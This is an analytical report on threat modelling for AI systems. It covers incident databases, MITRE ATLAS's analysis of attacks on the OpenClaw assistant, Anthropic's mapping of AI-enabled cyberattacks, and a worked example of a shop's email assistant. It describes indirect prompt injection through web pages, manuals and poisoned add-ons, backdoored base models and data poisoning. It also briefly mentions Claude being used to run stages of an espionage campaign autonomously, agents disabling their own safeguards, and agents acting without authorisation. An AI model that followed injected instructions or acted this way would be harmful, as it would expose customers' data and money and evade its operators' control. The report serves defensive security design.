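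The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since a journalist describing a fooled detector might use neither term.

Their better evidence came from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages, which then went to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these and stopped when they had found 100 that might be attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed the style of the imitated company's name, or left the name out, none of which requires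 computing a gradient.

But the sample includes only pages that made the detector unsure, so it would miss any page that passed as harmless with high confidence. The researchers also admit that they can't tell from a finished page how somebody made it. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in February 2023, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

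A phisher who crops a logo to get past an image classifier is still carrying out evasion, which is an attack on a model, so this argument doesn't show that such attacks are merely theoretical. The evidence is a reason to keep "evasion" in a catalogue and leave out subcategories for gradient algorithms.

The same paper describes four layers in Facebook's defences against spam. The first three detect automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour, mostly through well-known security practices. The last uses models to classify the content itself. A spammer has to get past all four, so an incident filed under "evasion" may also have involved a stolen account.

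Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a contest to evade phishing detectors. The winning team of two people needed 320 queries and finished on the last of 42 days. The third-placed team, a single person, needed 608 queries but finished after 12 days. The winners had waited to see how others did, so the difference in effort is smaller than the dates suggest. Still, an editor who puts query counts in a catalogue should add how much skill and preparation an attack takes.

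Researchers still repeat the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect intruders in network traffic, which outsiders usually can't query. But the paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it adds little evidence of its own. An attacker can also now attempt prompt injection on a language model by writing a sentence, so attackers' preference for easy methods has become a reason to expect attacks on models.

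### What the databases count

By March 2026, the AI Incident Database had grown to 1,366 incidents, described in 5,499 reports, or about four reports per incident (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). If the ratio was similar in 2022, the 1,600 reports that Apruzzese and colleagues searched covered only about 400 incidents.

The database includes any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, whether or not anyone attacked it. Dividing the number of attacks on models by 1,366 would therefore give the share of recorded incidents that involve such attacks, not how often attackers choose them. Researchers who use part of the database add their own selection rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) used 320 incidents linked to 47 AI vendors, which suits a study of those vendors' policies but leaves out incidents not linked to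 them.

ATLAS is closer to what an editor needs, because its case studies concern attacks. MITRE counted 33 case studies in September 2025, and a later, undated guide from the training company EC-Council gives 57. The guide calls them all "real-world", but some are demonstrations by researchers, as the OpenClaw cases below show. A percentage based on the whole list would therefore partly measure what researchers find interesting.

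*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from a failure to follow established security and privacy practices. That supports including conventional threats, but "many" is imprecise and 32 incidents are few. Even if they were a random sample, a share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

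| Source | Cases | What it includes | Main problem for estimating shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, March 2026 | 1,366 incidents | Alleged harm or near-harm involving AI | Needs no attacker |
| ATLAS, September 2025 | 33 case studies | Attacks on AI systems, including demonstrations | Depends on what people study and submit |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2024 | 32 incidents | AI security incidents, old and newly collected | Small and not random |

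Combining sources doesn't remove these problems. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 threats, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. Because papers supplied 59% of the threats, how often an attack appears in the list would reflect what researchers study more than what criminals do.

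### Four cases against one assistant

A MITRE (2026) newsletter describes OpenClaw as an open-source assistant that can clear its user's inbox, send emails, manage a calendar and check in for flights. It is similar to the company's email assistant but more powerful. In February 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (MITRE, 2026) labelled four cases with ATLAS techniques, all of them findings or demonstrations by security researchers.

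The next table sorts them by this report's distinction between conventional threats and attacks on models, using MITRE's summaries.

| Case | Way in | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Control interfaces exposed to the internet | Conventional | The researcher gave the agent instructions through its chat |
| Poisoned add-on, or "skill" | Conventional (supply chain) | The add-on contained a malicious prompt |
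| Malicious link | Conventional (web flaw) | None needed |
| Malicious web page | Indirect prompt injection | The model followed the page's instructions |

Classified by how the attacker got in, one of the four cases was an attack on a model. Counting every case in which the attacker manipulated the model at some point raises the total to at least two, because it includes the poisoned add-on. The exposed interfaces could make it three. MITRE lists direct prompt injection among the common techniques, but an intruder who controls an assistant may only have to ask it for something, without overriding any instructions. The share is therefore 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on a counting rule that a database might not state.

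*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) makes the general point that conventional weaknesses can enable attacks on models, and weaknesses in models can worsen a conventional breach. A catalogue that allows only one category per incident would hide these connections.

Some evidence suggests that criminals also used OpenClaw's conventional weaknesses. Cheek (2026), in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, reports that attacks began within 72 hours of the assistant becoming popular. Among other methods, attackers exploited software flaws that let an outsider run code on the victim's machine. Cheek works for Flare, which sells threat intelligence, so independent confirmation would be useful.

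#### Old and new techniques

MITRE's table of results lists 13 techniques under nine tactics, not counting sub-techniques separately. Some have names from conventional security, such as "Drive-by Compromise", "Malicious Link" and "Escape to Host" (breaking out of an isolated environment into the machine that runs it). Others had been in ATLAS since September 2025, including those for poisoning an agent's context and stealing data through its tools.

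MITRE says it discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, but it also says that every technique had been demonstrated or used elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with "unique". The table doesn't mark which seven it means, so readers can't check whether each one needed its own entry or would have fitted under an older one.

Prompt injection, the use of an agent's tools, and changes to an agent's configuration recurred across the attack paths. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such techniques chokepoints. Starting with them makes sense because one control could block several paths. But four demonstrations don't support the word "likeliest" in the title, because they show what researchers tried, not how often criminals do the same.

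Several of the 13 techniques look too finely divided for a design review. MITRE describes OpenClaw's weakness in the same words for "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application", "Drive-by Compromise" and "LLM Prompt Injection". It recommends the same two controls for all three, and adds limits on the agent's permissions for "Drive-by Compromise". A team could handle all three under one heading that lists every control. MITRE recommends one of those controls, stopping the agent from using its tools on untrusted data, for five of the 13 techniques.

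"Modify AI Agent Configuration" is a better candidate for a separate entry. It recurred across the paths, and it directs attention to whether the agent can switch off its own safeguards, which a team might not consider if the entry said only "prompt injection". In February, MITRE still listed its mitigations as under investigation, so the label could help a team notice the threat but not decide how to respond.

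### People who used AI to attack

A much larger set of coded cases covers people who used AI to attack other systems. These cases show the results of applying a very detailed catalogue to real activity, but analysts can't use them to estimate how often attackers target AI.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned from using its Claude models between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail about the malicious activity to label it with ATT&CK, so the sample excludes people who revealed little. They summarised each account's activity and then labelled the techniques in it.

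The paper found all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics at the time, and 482 of its narrower entries, in the incident accounts. It calls the 482 "sub-techniques" in one place and "techniques" in another, and the number appears to include both. ATT&CK's lists for company networks and mobile devices held 831 entries in October 2026, so 482 would be about 58% of a catalogue of that size.

The accounts produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 each. That is close to the median of 16 distinct techniques per account, so an "observation" probably means one account's use of one technique, however many times it was used.

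#### What the finer labels revealed

Recording sub-techniques as well as techniques sometimes added very little information about what the accounts were doing. The most common technique was "Develop Capabilities", and of the 574 accounts that used it, 560 used its sub-technique "Malware Development".

Finer labels were more informative about what people did inside a network they had already entered. Several techniques, including stealing stored passwords and planting a web shell (which gives an intruder continuing access to a server), were three to five times as common in the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. About 84% of all accounts used the broad tactic "Defense Evasion", and the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts used it at roughly the same rate, so it didn't help tell them apart.

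The strongest marker of risk was lateral movement, which is a broad tactic. The 54 accounts that used AI to spread through a network had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A broad category can therefore be more useful than hundreds of narrow ones if it separates higher-risk accounts from the rest. The finding is partly circular, because Guru and colleagues say their risk score gives the most weight to lateral movement, password theft and web shells.

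#### Counting techniques is a poor measure of risk

The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. The number also differed little by skill level. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled people and 20 for the most skilled.

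The clearest example is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It stood out because the attackers had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack and decide what to do next.

Guru and colleagues fitted all 13,873 observations into ATT&CK, but it had no entry for this kind of autonomous operation. Dividing the existing techniques more finely would not have helped, because the missing information was how the techniques were linked. They propose new categories that cut across the existing ones, which is similar to adding a dimension to a taxonomy. In its October 2026 release, MITRE added techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible.

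The risk scores measure how concerning Anthropic finds a case of misuse, and they don't predict whether an attack will succeed. A company that wants to know which techniques cause the most damage would need figures on losses.

### Whether two coders would agree

Neither MITRE, in its OpenClaw report, nor Guru and colleagues report how often two people gave the same case the same labels. Apruzzese and colleagues had two people inspect the phishing pages independently and then settle their differences in meetings. That probably caught some mistakes, but a final consensus doesn't show how often the two people disagreed at first.

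The closest evidence on AI threats comes from Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy. When two language models classified the same 200 attacks, they agreed on the target in 94.5% of cases and on the combination of target and technique in 80.5%. Two people who labelled 115 attacks at the taxonomy's finest level reached a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.70. These attacks came from research papers, whose writers usually explain exactly what they did, whereas victims often don't know what an attacker did or won't disclose it. Grosse and colleagues found that published incidents lacked crucial information about the company and its AI application.

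Agreement on real incidents is therefore probably lower, but it is hard to say by how much. The OpenClaw cases suggest that coders can have trouble choosing even between "conventional" and "attack on a model" when one attack includes both. Coders could record how the attacker got in, any manipulation of a model and the final harm in three separate fields, so that they no longer have to decide which step matters most. Anyone who wanted the share of attacks in each category could then calculate it under whichever rule they preferred.

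A researcher could already run a small test on the espionage campaign by comparing Anthropic's 30 techniques with those MITRE lists in *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*. However, MITRE worked from Anthropic's published account, while Anthropic could see the attackers' activity on its own service. Some differences would reflect what each organization knew, and others would come from changes to ATT&CK between the times the two lists were made.

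In a better test, several analysts would label the same incident reports at a broad and a narrow level. Some of the reports should be very short, to show whether analysts leave the narrow label blank or guess.

### Attacks missing from the records

Incident databases contain only attacks that somebody recognised and reported. They probably miss some kinds of attack on models more often than conventional attacks, since a stolen password may leave an unusual login in a log, while an attempt to steal a model can look like ordinary use. If attackers carried out 100 attacks of each kind, and victims reported 80 of the conventional ones and 10 of those on models, attacks on models would make up 11% of the records despite being half of all attacks.

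Other habits bias the figures in the opposite direction, toward model-specific attacks. Researchers and journalists are more likely to write about a new trick against a chatbot than about another stolen password. If an intruder uses that password to copy a model, the victim may report an ordinary data breach without mentioning AI. No single correction would fix both problems, because nobody knows how large either one is.

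Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) say in *Position* that attackers increasingly exploit weaknesses in AI systems and that shared ways of reporting such incidents are beginning to appear, partly because regulations require them. Companies might therefore report more incidents, and the number of recorded attacks could then rise sharply even if attackers do nothing different.

Catalogues also have gaps when they assume that every threat has an outside attacker. The 2026 cases of AI agents acting without authorisation test such catalogues. In a working draft, the security engineer ekr (2026) advises planning for a model to misbehave even when nobody is attacking it.

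Rare attacks are the hardest to judge from counts. If a kind of attack never appears in 32 randomly chosen incidents, it could still make up as much as 9% of all incidents, at the usual 95% confidence level. Grosse and colleagues did not choose their 32 incidents at random, so the true share could be higher than that.

A small share of incidents can also cause most of the harm. Suppose 95 conventional attacks cost $10,000 each and five attacks on models cost $1 million each. The attacks on models would be 5% of the incidents but about 84% of the losses. An editor might reasonably use incident counts to decide which threats to list first, but before removing a rare threat, the editor would also need some idea of how much damage it could do.

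## Choosing the threats for one system

A team that has picked a catalogue still has to decide which entries apply to the system it is building. Several published methods help with this, and it is easiest to compare them on one example. Suppose an online shop that sells household appliances builds an assistant to answer customers' emails. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

The shop's engineers downloaded a language model that another company had published. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 old support tickets, each with a customer's email and an employee's reply, and plan to repeat this every few months with new tickets. The model runs on a fixed number of rented servers. Before answering an email, the assistant looks up the customer's orders and reads product manuals on manufacturers' public websites. It can refund up to $20 per order without human approval.

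### Assets and access

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with what a team wants to protect, including things as abstract as users' trust. The shop's team lists these assets:

- the money available for refunds
- customers' names, addresses and orders
- the fine-tuned model and the tickets behind it
- the accuracy of the advice, since a wrong answer about wiring an oven could injure someone
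- the accounts the assistant uses to look up orders and pay refunds

The team then writes down who can reach the system.

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Anyone with an email address | Send text to the assistant and read its replies |
| Manufacturers | Change the manuals it reads |
| The base model's publisher | Set the model's parameters before the shop downloads it |
| Support employees | Write replies that become training data |
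| Engineers | Change the assistant's model, instructions and permissions |

Microsoft also suggests deciding early what the system should never do. The shop's assistant must never show one customer another customer's data, or send a refund to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order.

### Methods that start with questions

Marshall and colleagues sort their review questions into three groups, covering training data, harmful actions and outside suppliers, and list related threats for each. The shop would answer yes to "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?", which makes poisoning a relevant threat. It would also answer yes to a question about pre-built models, which makes backdoors and supply-chain attacks relevant.

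Many of the other questions are open-ended, such as "What does trolling look like to your product/service?" They are good for starting a discussion, but the team has to work out for itself which threats are irrelevant. The list also dates from 2019 and has no entry for prompt injection, which is probably the shop's most obvious problem.

The guidance covers conventional threats in one entry, on flaws in the software around a model, which refers readers to their usual secure-development practices. It also compares each attack on a model to a conventional threat. For example, it compares a backdoored model to a compromised software update, so a security engineer who has never heard of backdoored models would at least know which colleague to ask.

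OWASP's *AI Security Overview* introduces the AI Exchange, a guide of more than 300 pages that is separate from OWASP's top-ten lists. Its questions are more specific, and most answers lead directly to a threat. The table shortens eight of them and applies them to the shop.

| Question | Shop's answer | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | Yes | Direct and indirect prompt injection |
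| Who trains or fine-tunes it? | The publisher and the shop | Tampered base model, poisoned training data |
| Who runs it? | The shop | Tampering with the model in use |
| Does the system add data to the input? | Yes, orders and manuals | Manipulation or leaks of that data |
| Does the model classify things? | Partly, since it decides which complaints merit a refund | Evasion |
| Can it trigger actions? | Yes | More harm from the threats above |
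| Is the training data sensitive? | Yes | Personal data in replies, theft of the tickets |
| Is the model valuable, or open to evasion? | Not valuable, but partly open to evasion | Model theft |

OWASP treats "the supplier" and "you" as alternative answers to the question about training. A company that fine-tunes a supplier's model needs both answers, and if it chooses only one, it could miss the threats that go with the other. Elsewhere on the page, OWASP does advise teams to record responsibilities for each component instead of giving the whole product one label.

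After the questions, the team considers whether each remaining threat would do enough harm to need treatment. OWASP says a team need not stop attackers from reconstructing its training data if that data isn't sensitive. It also says a team can leave indirect prompt injection untreated if it worries only about leaks and the system has no way to send data to an attacker. This second example is riskier because a team could easily overlook a way for data to get out. OWASP warns on the same page that a model's output can leak data through a link to an image on the attacker's server. The shop can't leave prompt injection untreated on these grounds, because its assistant sends emails and pays refunds.

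The Exchange covers threats to AI assets, including conventional threats such as training data theft. It leaves threats to other assets, such as a user database, to the organisation's existing security programme.

### Methods that start with assets or development

STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, describe, adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that began in the military and later spread to aerospace and manufacturing. It has four steps:

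1. The owners of each asset list its functions.
2. The team notes which functions depend on other assets.
3. It identifies defects that could impair each function, with their causes or effects.
4. Security analysts match the failures to threats, using the STRIDE categories.

The shop's tickets are meant to show the model good replies. They would fail at this if some contained false advice, and an attacker who put it there would be tampering. Starting from an asset's purpose narrows the list to failures that affect something the team needs. It can also reveal problems that no catalogue contains, because the team also asks what the asset must not do. An attacker could cause the same failure by breaking in and altering the tickets or by sending a stream of deceptive emails, so the analysis includes conventional threats when they affect a machine-learning asset. The shop's payment system would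 still need its own analysis.

*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss), short for "attacks on dataset, model and input", starts with the development process. It supplies a standard diagram of ten processes, from setting requirements to monitoring the finished model. The team deletes what it doesn't use, adds whatever is missing, such as the shop's downloaded base model, and goes through the result looking for attacks in the three parent categories. The taxonomy includes only a few conventional threats, such as floods of requests and the interception of data on its way to a model, so the team has to consider other software threats separately.

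*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called ThreatFinderAI. Users choose a main asset and a security goal, then draw the system with symbols for AI components. The software identifies the assets in the drawing and looks up threats to them in existing catalogues, including ATLAS and the AI Exchange. Users then filter the results and look up controls, and can finish by estimating the financial losses.

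The researchers applied the tool to a law firm that was considering a language model for drafting letters. The tool found ten assets in the drawing. Choosing confidentiality as the goal reduced these to four, and the firm concentrated on customer information, for which the tool listed six threats. The users removed threats to model development, which left three. They set aside one of those, theft from the firm's existing customer database, because the firm already knew about it.

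Two threats is a very short list, and some of the filtering looks unsafe. The firm gave little attention to its case files because another company supplied them and they weren't critical to protect, but text from outside can carry instructions to the model. The shop would make the same mistake if it dismissed the manufacturers' manuals because they are public, since an attacker could use them to reach the refunds. A team that filters by asset should keep every source of text the model reads, even if the source itself has little value.

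### Demonstrations and independent tests

There is little evidence that any of these methods produces the right short list. Marshall and colleagues report no evaluation. OWASP's overview includes praise from security staff at companies such as Lenovo, but no trial of whether its questions help people choose the right threats. Mauri and Damiani illustrated STRIDE-AI on one application from a European research project, and von der Assen and colleagues point out that no users took part.

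The developers of two products went through ADMIn with its creators. One product was an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photographs. Its developers had good reasons, which anyone could check, for ruling out some threats. They ruled out theft of the data and the model because both were already public, and prompt injection because the app accepted only images.

The other product detects potholes and other road problems, and the reasons for excluding threats to it are weaker. The developers dismissed floods of requests because only known clients could use the software, although an attacker might take over a client's account. They dismissed interception because they trusted their cloud provider. Kumar and colleagues rule out model extraction because the software was open source, but the training data was private, and publishing a program's code doesn't necessarily publish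 the trained model. The two case studies show that developers can complete the steps. Nobody compared their lists with an independent analysis, so the number of missed threats is unknown.

ThreatFinderAI had a more demanding trial, though its developers ran it. Four experts first analysed a healthcare platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then analysed it with the tool, and the experts judged their work. Four of the seven, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, found every relevant threat.

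That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all those the experts had found. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have had a perfect score for relevant threats, but also 52 extra ones. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how many irrelevant ones people kept. The study also had no comparison group working without the tool. Participants rated the tool's usability between 45 and 85 out of 100, with an average of 62.

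In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) independently tested ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI and a third method on a company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's top ten for LLM applications. The methods found different threats, and all three gave limited support for some kinds of risk, particularly in the software supply chain and in how people use the system. The shop has a supply-chain risk in its base model, so it shouldn't rely on any of the three alone.

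Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods after reading a report of the results. They hadn't used the methods themselves, so their answers about effort were predictions. Coverage of ten broad risks is also a poor guide to how many irrelevant threats a method adds. Still, this is better evidence than a demonstration by a method's inventors, who know how to use it and want it to succeed.

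Since no method has a clear advantage in testing, the shop's team uses OWASP's questions, which are the most specific. It then checks the answers against its own table of who can reach the system.

### Screening the attacks on the model

The team keeps a parent category if somebody has the access an attack needs and the result would matter. It expands the category only where the subcategories need different controls, tests, priorities or owners.

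*Prompt injection* stays, because anyone can send the assistant an email. The team splits it by the source of the text, emails or manuals. For emails, the main control is for the support software team to give the assistant access only to the orders of the verified customer it is answering. For manuals, the people who manage product information can have the assistant read saved copies from approved websites, and can check any changes to them.

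The team doesn't divide the email category into direct and indirect injection, because the same limits apply to both. A customer who writes "approve my refund" is arguably using the assistant, while instructions hidden in a message the customer has forwarded come from someone else. The limits also apply to a customer who keeps rewording a false complaint until they get a refund, so the team puts that in the same entry. Most taxonomies would separate it, since it is black-box evasion and involves no instructions.

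*Tampered base model* stays because someone outside the shop trained the model. Checking the downloaded file against the publisher's official fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file) would reveal a substitute but not a backdoor in the publisher's own version, so the team also tests the model's behaviour. Dividing backdoors by type of trigger wouldn't change either check.

*Poisoned tickets* stays on the list because outsiders write half of each ticket. The team trains only on replies that employees wrote, since the assistant's own replies might include the results of a successful attack. The shop already tests for hidden triggers because of the base model. If it runs those tests after fine-tuning, they cover triggers from both the base model and the tickets, so the shop doesn't need separate entries for label flipping and backdoors, though that split can be useful for other systems.

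*Leaks of training data* stay on the list because the model might repeat a customer's address from an old ticket. The shop can remove personal details before training. It can leave out membership inference, which OWASP recommends considering only when being in the data is itself sensitive. Here, an attacker would learn only that someone once wrote to an appliance shop.

*Model stealing* is harder to dismiss. A limit on emails would slow it down, but some published methods need fewer than 100 queries. A stronger reason to leave it out is that anyone can download the base model for free, and the shop's version adds little beyond handling questions about ovens well. A thief could use a copy to prepare attacks, but the public model already works fairly well for that.

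The team excludes the direct form of *white-box evasion* because no outsider has the parameters of the fine-tuned model. An attacker could still use the public base model to work out a string of text and send it in an email. The team covers that under the entry for emails, where the limits on refunds and order lookups apply however the attacker chose the words.

### When an existing threat model is enough

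The shop already has a threat model for its website, offices and payments. Copying it into the assistant's analysis would waste time and leave two versions to maintain. The analysis should refer to the existing model and cover a conventional threat only when the AI component changes that threat's likelihood, impact or control.

For SQL injection in the website, the shop can refer to its existing threat model. An attacker who could write to the order database might plant instructions there for the assistant to read, but the attacker could already alter orders and addresses, and the shop would fix the flaw in the same way. Read literally, the rule would still bring SQL injection into the analysis, because the planted instructions are a new effect. But almost any conventional threat changes slightly when a company adds an AI component, so the rule is useful only if it is limited to changes that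 would lead the team to do something different.

A flood of email would not raise the shop's server costs, and employees can answer urgent messages if the assistant is too slow. The existing limits on incoming mail are therefore enough.

Stolen credentials need to be split into two threats. A stolen password for an ordinary staff account can stay in the existing threat model, because the assistant makes little difference to it. A stolen engineer's account belongs in the new one, because an intruder could use it to rewrite the assistant's instructions or copy the model, along with any personal data it has memorised. To guard against this, the shop could require a second engineer to approve changes and restrict who can download the model file.

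*Excessive refund permissions.* Any software account can have more permissions than it needs, but the assistant makes abuse more likely because anyone can try to talk it into paying. It also requires a different control, since a model may not follow an instruction to stay within a limit. OWASP advises enforcing such limits in the surrounding systems. If the assistant handles 1,000 emails a day and someone publishes wording that works, the shop could lose $20,000 in a day. Having the payment system stop automatic refunds at $500 a day and send the rest to an employee would cap the loss at $500.

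Microsoft argues that impact should determine a threat's priority, because a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a very large service. In the shop it would happen about once in three years, so likelihood deserves more weight there. Microsoft's argument still applies to deliberate attacks, because people repeat an attack that works.

The rule may lead teams to assume that somebody else has covered the threat. The pothole detector's developers relied on their cloud provider this way, and some engineers in the earlier interviews thought security was another department's job. An entry containing only "see existing threat model" could make this worse by making the threat look settled.

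The shop can reduce this risk by naming an owner for every referral. The owner has to point to the part of the existing threat model that covers the assistant and confirm that the controls apply to the assistant. If no part does, the threat goes back on the assistant's list. For threats that a supplier should handle, OWASP recommends getting assurance that the supplier does so. If the supplier won't explain its protections, the shop can accept the risk, add its own protections, or choose another supplier.

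The shop should list a role in the table instead of a person's name, which can go out of date when people change jobs. It should also add the date of the last confirmation, so readers can see whether anyone has checked recently.

### The resulting list

| Threat | Decision | Reason | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and black-box evasion through emails | Include, separately from manuals | Anyone can send text; needs limits on refunds and order lookups | Support software lead |
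| Indirect prompt injection through manuals | Include, separately from emails | Outsiders control the text; needs approved sites and checked copies | Product information manager |
| Excessive refund permissions | Include | The assistant makes abuse more likely, and the payment system must enforce the limit | Payments lead |
| Tampered base model | Include, don't expand | Someone else trained it; the same checks cover all triggers | Machine-learning lead |
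| Poisoned tickets | Include, don't expand | Outsiders write part of the data; tests after fine-tuning cover backdoors too | Machine-learning lead |
| Personal data from tickets in replies | Include | The model may repeat details unless the shop removes them | Privacy officer |
| Stolen credentials that control the assistant | Include, separately from other accounts | An intruder could change its instructions or copy the model | Head of engineering |
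| Other stolen staff credentials | Refer to existing threat model | The assistant makes little difference | IT security manager |
| Model stealing | Exclude | A copy would be worth little more than the free base model | Machine-learning lead |
| White-box evasion | Exclude | Outsiders don't have the fine-tuned parameters | Machine-learning lead |
| Membership inference | Exclude | Having written to an appliance shop isn't sensitive | Privacy officer |

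The excluded threats have owners too, since somebody has to notice when the reason for an exclusion no longer holds. Another team could reasonably disagree with some of these decisions. It might keep model stealing as a low priority, for example, if it thought a competitor could learn more from the shop's old tickets than the shop had assumed. Because the reason is written down, the team can dispute that one point without repeating the whole analysis.

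### Changes that reopen an exclusion

OWASP warns that a change to a model, prompt, data source, tool, policy or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence about a system's security. Microsoft describes threat modelling for AI as continuing work, not a one-time checklist. A shop that adjusts its assistant every week can't repeat the whole analysis each time, but it can record the fact behind each exclusion or referral and review that decision when the fact changes.

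| Excluded or referred threat | Fact behind the decision | Change that should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | A copy would be worth little | The shop trains the model on confidential repair data or starts selling access to it |
| White-box evasion | The fine-tuned parameters are private | The shop publishes the model, puts it in a phone app or discovers a leak |
| Membership inference | Being a customer isn't sensitive | The shop starts selling medical equipment |
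| Other stolen staff credentials | Those accounts can't control the assistant | Support employees gain permission to edit its instructions |
| Floods of email | Costs are fixed and employees can take over | The shop moves to a supplier that charges by use, or cuts its support staff |

The person making one of these changes might not see it as a security decision. A manager who puts the model in a phone app, for example, may only want faster replies. The shop could add a question to the form that engineers fill in before changing the assistant, asking whether the change affects who can write to, query or copy the model, or what the model can do. If the answer is yes, the form would go to the owners of the affected rows.

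The same question would also identify changes that affect the included threats. Raising the refund limit from $20 to $200 makes prompt injection more profitable, and the payments lead might want a person to approve the larger refunds, even though the change gives no reason to reconsider the excluded threats.

The form won't cover changes outside the shop, such as a new attack or a change of ownership at a manufacturer whose manuals the assistant reads, so each exclusion also needs a review date. A yearly review might be enough for membership inference. The shop could review its decision on white-box evasion each time it fine-tunes the model, when its engineers are already running tests.
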